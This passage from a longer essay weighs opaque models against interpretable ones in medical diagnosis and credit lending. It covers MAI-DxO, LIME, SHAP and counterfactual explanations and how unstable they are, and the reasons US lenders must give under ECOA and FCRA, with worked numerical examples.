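A 2025 study suggests how much an institution might give up by insisting on understanding. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes MAI-DxO, a system that imitates a panel of physicians with different approaches to diagnosis. The company tested it on 304 interactive cases drawn from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, measuring diagnostic accuracy and the resources used. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, MAI-DxO got 85% right, while 21 American and British generalists got 19.9%.

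On a hundred such cases, the system would get about 65 more right than the physicians. The lender's boosted trees avoid four defaults in every thousand loans. London's argument is much stronger when the gap is as large as the one between the system and the physicians.

But the test probably exaggerates the gap. The physicians could not use search engines or textbooks, or consult colleagues or specialists, and few doctors work like that.

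The results are good evidence that MAI-DxO diagnoses simulated cases better than generalists working without their usual aids. They don't show that patients would be healthier if hospitals used it. Real patients forget symptoms, describe them badly and refuse tests. Nobody in a simulation receives treatment, so the study could not count people harmed by treatment they didn't need. Hospitals would also probably have physicians use the system rather than replace them with it, and the combination could do better or worse than either alone. Véliz and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how reliable such systems are, which they call automation complacency. By London's standard, Microsoft's results justify a trial with real patients, and hospitals should wait for its outcome before relying on the system.

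### Trusting a reliable process

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer computational reliabilism, a general theory of when people may believe an opaque system. It adapts an older theory of knowledge, in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust their eyesight on this basis without knowing any optics. Durán and Jongsma argue that if an opaque system is reliable, hospital staff may likewise believe the chemotherapy dose it calculates.

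They accept four kinds of evidence for reliability. Developers can check the system's results against known solutions and experimental data. They can test whether a result reflects something real or an artefact of the model. They can also look at how similar methods have performed and ask experts in the field. Accuracy on held-out data is only part of the first kind.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that transparency could justify trusting a predictor instead. If a second program explains the first, someone has to show that the explanation is right, and the second program may be just as opaque. This is a fair objection to post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a scorecard, which people can read without a second program. Durán and Jongsma suspect that building interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI. It didn't on the FICO data, at least, where a readable model matched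 boosted trees.

High accuracy is not enough on this theory, as Durán (2025) illustrates in *Beyond transparency*. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from everyone else. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán still denies that the network could justify believing that a stranger is a criminal, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network was given only faces. A reliabilist must therefore ask whether it makes sense to predict the target from the inputs, so some understanding is part of the evidence for reliability.

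Reliability also raises what philosophers call the generality problem. A process is reliable only over some range of cases, and it is often unclear which range matters. The boosted trees might be reliable for the 60,000 people they approve but poor at judging the 2,000 who recently became self-employed. The overall figure is the wrong one to use for an applicant in that smaller group. The lender can test any large enough group it thinks of, but it may not think of the ones where the model does poorly.

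Durán and Jongsma themselves say that a reliable result can justify a belief without justifying an action. Suppose an algorithm correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both could say they were putting safety first, so someone still has to weigh the options. In lending, software can turn a score just below the cut-off into a refusal without anyone doing so. Their argument therefore supports the lender's estimate of risk but not an automatic refusal. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

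### Evidence that goes out of date

Véliz and colleagues contrast aspirin, which works the same way every year, with algorithms, many of which change as they receive new data. They imagine an algorithm that rates cancers as more serious when patients live near a toxic factory. This is correct at first, but if the factory closes and the algorithm does not adjust, it will recommend surgery for people who don't need it.

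The lender could avoid one of these problems by not retraining its boosted trees, but it can't keep its applicants the same. Doctors can often rely on a drug trial from decades ago because human bodies change slowly. Antibiotics are one exception. They can stop working as bacteria evolve, so doctors have to keep checking for resistance. A credit model is more like an antibiotic, since pandemic relief changed the meaning of a clean payment record within weeks.

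A system can also be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched local doctors' best judgement. The doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but the system's success in American hospitals was not enough to show that it would be reliable in those countries.

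Understanding a model helps staff recognise when it may need revisiting, and a record of past accuracy can't replace that. Staff who can see that a model adds risk for a certain postcode will know to revisit it when a factory there closes, while those using an opaque model may have to wait until enough predictions have gone wrong to reveal the problem.

### Whether critics ask more of machines than of people

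Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A loan officer may like a well-dressed applicant within seconds, then cite the applicant's income as the reason for approving the loan, and may even believe it. Yet in 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords wanted to bar any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should explain their decisions as people do, by naming the few factors that mattered most, and should not have to describe their inner workings.

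Psychological experiments support their view of people. Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. But in follow-up experiments, these people tended to keep choosing the face they had defended. Giving a reason seems to have influenced their later choices.

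An officer who refuses someone for a short employment history will face criticism for approving a similar applicant with a shorter one, so the officer has a motive to apply the stated reason consistently. A post-hoc explanation of the boosted trees does not constrain their later scores in this way. The trees are more consistent than any officer in that they always give identical files identical scores, but those scores need not be consistent with the explanation.

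An officer can also answer questions and reconsider a decision. If an applicant says that a missed payment was the bank's mistake, the officer can look into it. The boosted trees use only the data in their columns, so someone else has to hear the applicant and correct the file.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but argues that they are opaque in a familiar way. In Hill's view, human reasoning changes slowly and varies little between people, whereas opaque models differ widely, change quickly and may find new ways to discriminate. Part of Hill's case concerns AI that might destroy humanity, which hardly applies to a model of loan defaults, and Hill gives no real example of a new form of discrimination. Still, a prejudiced officer affects only the applicants they see, while a fault in the lender's model could affect all 100,000 applicants.

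The lender's alternative to an opaque model is a scorecard or an additive model, either of which staff can read, rather than a loan officer's judgement. The double-standard argument is relevant when an opaque model would replace human judgement, as it might in diagnosis, but it gives the lender no reason to prefer the less readable of two models.

### What a refused applicant needs

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* bases the case for explanation on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", meaning the ability to plan around an institution's rules, contest its decisions and have some say in the rules themselves. This case doesn't depend on whether the model makes mistakes. The interest matters most when an institution has power over people who can't reasonably avoid it. Credit is a plausible example, since many people can't buy a home without it.

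One of her cases is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father and would not have known they had anything to complain about. Even if the test had been right about 95% of applicants, Behm could not have learned from that figure whether he was among the other 5% or what he could do about it. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* similarly argues that an opaque algorithm can threaten people's autonomy even if it is reliable and fair.

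Vredenburgh thinks people need to know the rules, and what generally causes the outcomes those rules reward, in order to plan. A borrower would want to know what tends to help people repay, and which of those things the lender counts. To contest a decision, Vredenburgh thinks they need to know the rule and the reasons for having it. Muralidharan and Savulescu also put justification ahead of transparency when people want to challenge a decision. A scorecard alone would not provide that justification, because an applicant who learns that a short employment history lowered their score by 30 points still doesn't know why it should.

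Vredenburgh would let institutions use a complex model to make decisions and a simpler set of rules to explain them, which would keep the burden tolerable. But she also says false explanations are useless or harmful, and simple rules that don't always match the model will mislead some applicants, as Rudin objected.

Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, doubt that self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation. They argue that a useful explanation must be true and open to independent checking, and that meeting both requirements makes decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. They think institutions sometimes owe people a full explanation anyway, for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. The strength of this objection depends on how much accuracy an institution would lose. The invented lender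 would lose $360,000 a year by using its additive model, or $9 for each person it refuses, and it could give each of those people an explanation taken from the model itself.

### Terms both sides could accept

London and Véliz disagree about how worried to be, but both want randomised evidence of outcomes. The lender can get it from its random approvals, and a hospital could get it by randomly assigning some patients to physicians who use MAI-DxO. People who care most about explanation would have little reason to object, because such a trial can also expose harms that nobody could find by inspecting the model.

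A stable setting is harder to secure, since no lender controls the economy. But a lender can restrict the model to the kinds of loan and applicant in the trial, and stop relying on the trial's evidence when either changes. London's proposal to approve models for specific tasks implies such a limit, as does Durán's view that reliability may be local.

The remaining condition is a route of appeal. Vredenburgh would want applicants to know the main factors and why the lender thinks they matter, so that they can say more than that the result seems wrong. The person hearing the appeal would also need the authority to change the decision. Durán and Jongsma, who want experts to deliberate before acting on a result, could accept this too.

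Some appeals would work as well with the boosted trees as with a scorecard. If an applicant shows that a default on their file belongs to someone with the same name, staff can correct the file and run the model again. But an applicant may accept the facts and argue that one of them should not have counted so heavily. Staff can look up how many points that fact carried on a scorecard, but with the boosted trees they would have to rely on a post-hoc explanation, and the appeal would depend on how accurate that explanation was.

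## What after-the-fact explanations can show

An applicant who thinks one fact on his file counted too heavily needs an accurate account of how much it counted. For an opaque model, that account usually comes from one of three methods. LIME fits a small, readable model to the opaque model's behaviour on inputs similar to the applicant's. SHAP divides the applicant's risk estimate among the inputs. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the file that would have reversed the decision. SHAP is among the methods UK financial firms use most, according to a survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

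### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain one refusal, the program makes thousands of copies of the applicant's file, changes some of the inputs in each copy at random, and runs the opaque model on all of them. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real file. It keeps only a few inputs, often ten or fewer, so that a person can read the answer. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

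L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, L is the weighted sum of squared differences between f and g over all the copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Each copy's weight is π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the real file, so closer copies count more. The user chooses σ. With a small σ, the explanation describes the model's behaviour very close to the applicant. A larger σ averages over a wider region, and the resulting explanation can differ.

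Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough for them to know which inputs mattered, and it found more than 90% of those inputs. They accept that no linear model will fit well if the opaque model's estimates curve or jump sharply even for inputs close to the applicant's. LIME can measure how well its linear model fits, so anyone using it should ask for that figure.

### Shapley values

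SHAP starts from a different question, which is how to share out the difference between the applicant's estimate and some starting estimate. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed using Shapley values for this. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software has to fill the gap with a value from somewhere else. In the simplest version, which Merrick and Taly (2019) describe in *The Explanation Game*, the value comes from one reference applicant. The software begins with her file and replaces her inputs with the refused applicant's, one at a time. Input i then gets the share

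φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The model has n inputs, and the sum is over every set S of them that excludes i. The term v(S) is the model's estimate when the inputs in S come from the refused applicant and the rest from the reference applicant. The second bracket is the change in the estimate when input i is changed from the reference applicant's value to the refused applicant's, after those in S. The first bracket weights these changes so that φᵢ is their average over every order of replacement.

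Suppose the lender's boosted trees give a refused applicant a 16% risk of default. He differs from a reference applicant in only two inputs, his higher card utilisation and a recent missed payment. A second reference applicant has even lower card utilisation than the first but missed a payment two years ago.

| Inputs taken from the refused applicant | First reference | Second reference |
|---|---|---|
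| None | 4% | 6% |
| Card utilisation only | 7% | 12% |
| Missed payment only | 9% | 8% |
| Both | 16% | 16% |

With the first reference, utilisation adds 3 points if the software replaces it first (from 4% to 7%) and 7 points if it replaces it second (from 9% to 16%), so its share is the average, 5 points. The missed payment adds 5 points when replaced first and 9 when replaced second. Its share is 7 points, which makes it the main reason. The two shares add up to 12 points, the difference between 16% and 4%.

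With the second reference, utilisation gets (6 + 8)/2 = 7 points and the missed payment gets (2 + 4)/2 = 3. Utilisation is now the main reason for the refusal, although the model and the applicant have not changed.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only shares of this kind with three desirable properties. The shares add up to the right total, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. The proof applies only after someone has decided how to fill in missing inputs, so it does not show that SHAP gives the one correct answer, as people sometimes think. Both calculations above have all three properties.

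The shares are also easy to misread. With the first reference, utilisation gets 5 points, but lowering the applicant's utilisation to hers would reduce his risk by 7 points, from 16% to 9%. The two inputs together add 4 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley calculation splits those 4 points equally between them. An additive model without combined terms has no extra points to split, if the shares are calculated from its score before conversion to a probability. A reader still has to choose a reference, but each input's share is then the difference between two points on its curve.

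### Choosing the reference group

Software normally compares the applicant with a group. Merrick and Taly prove that this gives the average of the answers from comparing the applicant with each member separately. With both reference applicants as the group, utilisation would get 6 points and the missed payment 5.

Merrick and Taly show how much the comparison group can matter with a model of LendingClub loans that rejected a borrower with a high income and an estimated risk of 28%. Compared with all applicants, his recently opened accounts got 10 points, while his credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio got none. Compared only with accepted applicants, his recently opened accounts got 11 points, his credit score and income got 2 each, and his debt-to-income ratio got 3. Merrick and Taly prefer the second comparison because a rejected borrower wants to know how he differs from people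 who got loans. *Do not explain without context* (2021) compares one credit applicant with all applicants, with only defaulters and with only repayers, and gets a different explanation each time. In an example from *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), comparing an applicant with the whole training set makes one input appear to have protected them from rejection.

The software also needs a rule for handling correlated inputs. Merrick and Taly imagine a removals firm whose model recommends every man and no woman. In the firm's data, 10% of applicants are women, and every good lifter is a man. The average recommendation is therefore 0.9, and a man who lifts well gets 1.0. The original definition of SHAP fills in missing inputs with values typical of people who share the known ones. Knowing that someone lifts well is then enough to infer that he is a man, so SHAP splits the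 difference of 0.1 equally between sex and lifting, even though the model ignores lifting. An auditor who relied on this split would underestimate the discrimination.

Kernel SHAP, a widely used version, avoids this by filling in each missing value without regard to the known ones, and attributes the whole 0.10 to sex. But it can create people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old who has had a credit card for 25 years, and a model's estimates for such people may be meaningless.

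### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed another kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A lender might tell someone with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough to get the loan. A program finds such a statement by searching for the smallest change to the application that would change the decision while every other input stays the same.

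Suppose the invented lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 8%. If the refused applicant had the first reference applicant's payment record, his estimated risk would be 7% and he would get the loan. If he had her card utilisation instead, his estimated risk would be 9% and the lender would still refuse him. The counterfactual answer is that he would have been approved without the missed payment.

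This is true but not very useful, because he can't undo a missed payment. The second reference applicant's lower utilisation would bring his risk down to exactly 8%, just low enough to get the loan, and he can lower his utilisation by paying off more of his card debt. Which change counts as smaller depends on how the program compares a missed payment with a percentage of a card limit. Wachter and colleagues leave open how to make that comparison and recommend giving people several counterfactuals, taking into account what they can change.

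Staff can check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered file, which they can't do with the shares in SHAP. But the counterfactual describes the current model, which the lender may retrain before the applicant pays off his cards. Paying them off might also use up his savings, which could be another input.

### Running the same method twice

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computing. With 20 inputs, there are 524,288 sets of the other inputs to consider for each input. Software therefore often uses a random sample of the sets and of the reference group, and a different sample can give a different answer.

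Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, using four datasets, two of them on credit, and several types of model, including XGBoost. They ran SHAP five times with 100 reference records each. In their example, a neural network refuses a woman a loan with high confidence. The first run gives the loan's size, its duration and her existing credit lines as the top three reasons. The second gives her savings, her checking account and her credit history. She would probably take quite different steps in response to the two lists.

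In tests across datasets and models, explanations disagreed substantially, even for confident predictions. On small datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, and on large ones it generally changed them less. One way of summarising SHAP's reference group made repeated runs more alike, but the resulting explanations could differ sharply from those based on the full group.

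The invented lender could avoid the randomness by using an exact version of SHAP for tree models. With a fixed reference group, the same file would then always get the same explanation, but similar applicants might still get different ones. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that SHAP values are stable only if the model is. In its example, age counts in favour of some people and against others of the same or nearly the same age. It recommends looking at many people's values together, but warns that even this can mislead if the model isn't additive.

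### When methods disagree

LIME and SHAP can also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations conflict. The data scientists did not expect the numbers to match, but most were concerned if the methods gave different top inputs, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input helped or hurt the applicant.

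Krishna and colleagues developed ways to measure these concerns. One measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top inputs that two methods have in common, so two lists of five with three inputs in common score 0.6. Stricter measures also require the shared inputs to have the same rank or direction. They compared six methods on several datasets, including COMPAS records with seven inputs and German credit records with twenty. With a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on the credit records, perhaps because there were more inputs to rank. Of the six methods, the invented lender could use only LIME and Kernel SHAP, because the other four need a model with smooth outputs and would not work on boosted trees.

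*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), which used the same German credit records, found that three versions of SHAP ranked the same ten inputs highest. LIME's top inputs included only six of those ten, yet LIME was the most stable method in the test. Stability alone is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right, because a method can consistently give results that differ from those of other methods.

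Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. Suppose an applicant uses 95% of his card limits and the trees' prediction is the same for any utilisation above 80%. SHAP may give utilisation a large share, because the reference applicants use much less. LIME may give it almost none, because small changes around 95% don't affect the prediction. The methods measure different things, and someone who sees only a ranked list of reasons can't tell which one it reflects.

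Krishna and colleagues showed 25 data scientists pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses about settling disagreements, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training the model so that explanation methods agree more. That would make the explanations less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

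### Explanations from someone with a stake in the answer

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that these ambiguities matter most when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want different things. A developer looking for faults in a model wants the most informative explanation, but a lender explaining why it refused a loan may prefer one that the applicant can't challenge.

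The lender can change its explanation without saying anything false by choosing a different method, settings, reference group, or even model. On one medical dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. On the German credit records, researchers found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of those that worked for boosted trees also worked for logistic regression. In a simple example with two groups, such as men and women, changing the reference group from one group to everybody moved almost all of the explanation from one input to another.

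In the worked refusal, for example, if the applicant says the missed payment was his bank's mistake, the lender could use the second reference and reply that utilisation was the main reason. The arithmetic would be correct, and the applicant would have no way of knowing that another reference gave the opposite answer.

An outside examiner could check the explanations, but Bordt and colleagues point out that the examiner would need to run the model to do so. They conclude that the examiner should ignore the explanations and test the model's decisions directly. That is good advice for detecting discrimination, which shows up across many decisions, but it does less for one applicant who wants to know why he was refused. The lender could limit its freedom to choose among explanations by fixing the method, settings and reference group before it refuses anyone, and by letting an examiner test its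 counterfactuals. It would still make the original choices, but it could not adjust them to suit each complaint.

### Whether seeing inside a model helps people catch its mistakes

Researchers have also tested whether people make better decisions when they can read the model itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the largest of these studies, reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight inputs. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

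People who were shown the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who were shown the eight-input model as a black box, even though following them more closely would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also included apartments whose prices the model got badly wrong. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model's, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment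 itself.

The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, so trained loan officers might do better. The researchers designed the misleading apartments by reading the model and noticing how heavily it weighted bathrooms. Reading the weights helped them find a flaw in advance, though it made people worse at spotting the flaw in a particular case. For the invented lender, this suggests that validators should study the model, while staff reviewing individual applications should give their own view first and get a warning when a file is unusual.

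The model must also be small. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what supposedly readable models would predict and how those predictions would change with different inputs. People made more mistakes when the calculation had more steps.

Ribeiro and colleagues got more encouraging results with LIME, but they asked people to judge a model instead of individual cases. They trained an image classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognise snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students had studied machine learning, and the researchers had designed the fault to be obvious once someone pointed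 to the snow. The apartment model's mistake was harder to see, because bathrooms are a sensible input and the model's error was failing to compare them with bedrooms.

### Finding faults and giving reasons

Post-hoc explanations work best as a way to find suspect variables. In another test by Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism with 94% held-out accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. A version trained without many such words scored 88.6% on the original test, but it scored 69.0% on a new set of web pages, compared with 57.3% for the first classifier. People without expertise in machine learning also used the explanations to choose words to remove from the first classifier. After three rounds, averaging 3.6 minutes each, the classifier did much better on the web pages.

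The lender's developers could do the same by running SHAP on several thousand applicants and listing the most influential inputs. If "date address last confirmed" came near the top, they would suspect leakage and retrain the model without it. The explanation wouldn't have to be exactly right, because they could check their suspicion against the retrained model, and a false lead would waste only a few hours.

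A list of influential inputs that contains nothing suspicious is weaker evidence. In Merrick and Taly's model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had the largest share in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, but its average share was close to zero because large positive and negative shares cancelled out. A list may also fail to reveal a pattern like the one for asthma, because asthma is a reasonable input for a pneumonia model. Someone would have to notice that it lowered the estimated risk.

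These methods are much less reliable for telling one person why the lender refused him, because he can't test whether the reason is right. Before launch, the lender could at least explain a year's refusals using several reasonable reference groups and count the people whose main reason changes. If that happened to one in ten, 4,000 of its 40,000 refused applicants would get a main reason that depended on which reference group the lender chose. US law would still require the lender to give each of them specific reasons.

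## Giving reasons to refused applicants in the United States

Two federal laws govern what the invented lender must tell the 40,000 people it refuses each year. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties when a decision relies on a credit report. Congress passed both in the 1970s, before lenders used boosted trees, and neither makes an exception for models that are hard to explain.

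### What the lender must tell people

ECOA at first banned only discrimination based on sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added other grounds, including race, religion, national origin and age, and required lenders to give reasons for refusals. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now writes the rules under the act, describes the purposes of this requirement. Lenders who know they will have to explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who learn the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake.

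Section 1002.9 of Regulation B gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either states the reasons or explains how to get them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach its passing score or fell short of its internal standards.

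Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if it would puzzle the applicant. The CFPB doesn't require a fixed number of reasons, but it thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

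The commentary also requires lenders that combine a score with human judgement to give reasons from the stage the applicant failed. If the score alone leads to a refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the score is borderline and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as a reason.

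FCRA has a different purpose. Its notices alert people to negative information about them, according to *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* in the Federal Reserve publication *Consumer Compliance Outlook*. People then have 60 days to ask for details so that they can correct errors. A lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the statute's definition of these factors, under which they are listed in order of their effect on the score. FCRA's notice duties also apply to employers, landlords and insurers who use consumer reports.

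Disclosing the key factors behind a credit score does not satisfy ECOA. Suppose a lender buys a score from a credit bureau and uses it as one input to its own model. The bureau's score may be lower because the applicant opened several new accounts, while the lender's model led it to refuse the loan mainly because of a short employment history. The key factors would be correct, but the applicant would not learn why the lender refused the loan.

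### Reason codes from a scorecard

Suppose the lender scores the refused applicant from the earlier example with a scorecard of four characteristics and a passing score of 107.

| Characteristic | His points | Average of people who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 15 | 31 | 33 |
| Card utilisation | 12 | 24 | 32 |
| Age of oldest account | 22 | 25 | 27 |
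| Debt ratio | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Total | 79 | 108 | 121 |

The CFPB accepts two ways of choosing reasons from a table like this. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. Missed payments then come first (16 points below), followed by card utilisation (12) and the age of his oldest account (3). Or the lender can compare him with the average for all applicants, which puts card utilisation first (20), then missed payments (18) and account age (5). His debt ratio isn't a reason under either method because he scored above average on it in both comparisons.

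The lender turns the largest shortfalls into reason codes, the standard phrases that appear in the notice. The CFPB's sample form has 23 of them and a blank for any other reason, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Here the lender would probably give two reasons, because a three-point shortfall is hard to call a principal reason.

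The two methods give the same main reasons for this applicant but in a different order. With a dozen characteristics, they could also produce different lists of four reasons. The CFPB accepts any other method that produces results substantially similar to either one's, so lenders have always had some choice.

### Reason codes from boosted trees

Boosted trees don't give points for each factor, so most lenders would turn to SHAP, which is closer to the accepted methods than it looks. On a scorecard, if SHAP fills in each missing input without regard to the others, an input's share is the applicant's points for that input minus the comparison group's average points for it. This matches the first method exactly when the comparison group is people who barely passed, and the second when it is all applicants.

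The resemblance weakens when inputs interact. In the worked example of a refusal, the main reason depended on the choice of reference applicant. That choice need not have affected the notice, because only two inputs differed, the missed payment and card utilisation. The lender could list both, and ECOA does not require it to rank them. When an applicant differs from the comparison group in dozens of inputs, the choice of group can determine which reasons the notice gives.

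To stay close to the first method accepted in the commentary, the lender should compare refused applicants with people whose estimated risk was just under the 8% cut-off. The two reference applicants had estimated risks of 4% and 6%, so neither fits that description.

It also has to decide how to combine related inputs. Suppose the trees use three measures of card utilisation, over one month, three months and a year, and SHAP gives an applicant these shares:

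| Input | Share of the extra risk |
|---|---|
| Missed payment | 3.0 points |
| New accounts | 2.5 points |
| Short employment | 2.5 points |
| Debt ratio | 2.0 points |
| Each of three measures of card utilisation | 1.5 points |

Card utilisation doesn't appear if the lender lists the four largest inputs, but it is the most important reason, with 4.5 points, if the lender first adds up the three measures of it. Grouping is the safer choice, since a lender can't leave out a principal reason just because its developers split it into three columns. But a group as broad as "credit history" would cover most of a credit bureau file and tell the applicant almost nothing.

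### The CFPB's circulars on complex models

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that lenders had to give refused applicants specific and accurate reasons, even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. Lenders could not use an algorithm that prevented them from giving such reasons, and could not defend themselves by saying they did not understand their own model. In a footnote, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders had to be able to check that the explanations were accurate, which might not be possible with less interpretable models.

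The 2023 circular addressed lenders that tick the nearest reason on the sample form. If a lender using a model refuses someone because of their profession, the CFPB wrote, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender used profession as a guide to future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be inadequate too, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods bought. The CFPB pointed to a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and nightclubs.

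That standard would be hard to meet with a model like Nubank's transformer, which reads hundreds of raw transactions. It might raise an applicant's estimated risk because of a sequence of payments that no reason code describes. Giving "recent card transactions" as the reason would be too vague, and a list of 200 transactions would be accurate but useless to the applicant.

Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) objected that the CFPB was asking for more detail than its own form provides. The form includes phrases as general as "unable to verify income", so lenders that used new kinds of data would face a stricter rule than those that used credit bureau data. The objection has some merit, since the commentary allows "length of residence" with no further detail. But length of residence is a single fact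 that the applicant already knows, while a purchasing history contains thousands of facts and the applicant can't tell which ones counted.

### What remains after the withdrawal

The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It gave three reasons in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025): it now wanted to issue only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement and so had less need of guidance, and companies had no strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. The agency described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

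When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew the circulars, it did not argue that either had misread the law. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out that the statute, the regulation and the official commentary did not change (NCLC, 2025). The circulars had never created duties of their own, and a court can still find their reasoning persuasive or reject it.

The lender is now less likely to face action by the CFPB, which said it would reduce its enforcement to what statutes require. But the agency noted that state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and bank regulators have overlapping powers. The CFPB amended other parts of Regulation B in April 2026 but did not change the notice rules. The law firm Hudson Cook tells lenders in *Sharpen Your Edge* that the notice duties "remain fully intact" when they use AI.

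### Whether the duty rules out opaque models

The duty arguably amounts to a ban on opaque models in practice. The lender must describe the principal reasons accurately, but the reasons SHAP gives depend on the comparison group, and another method may give different ones. If several conflicting lists are equally defensible, it is hard to call any one of them accurate. The CFPB's footnote about validation also supports this reading.

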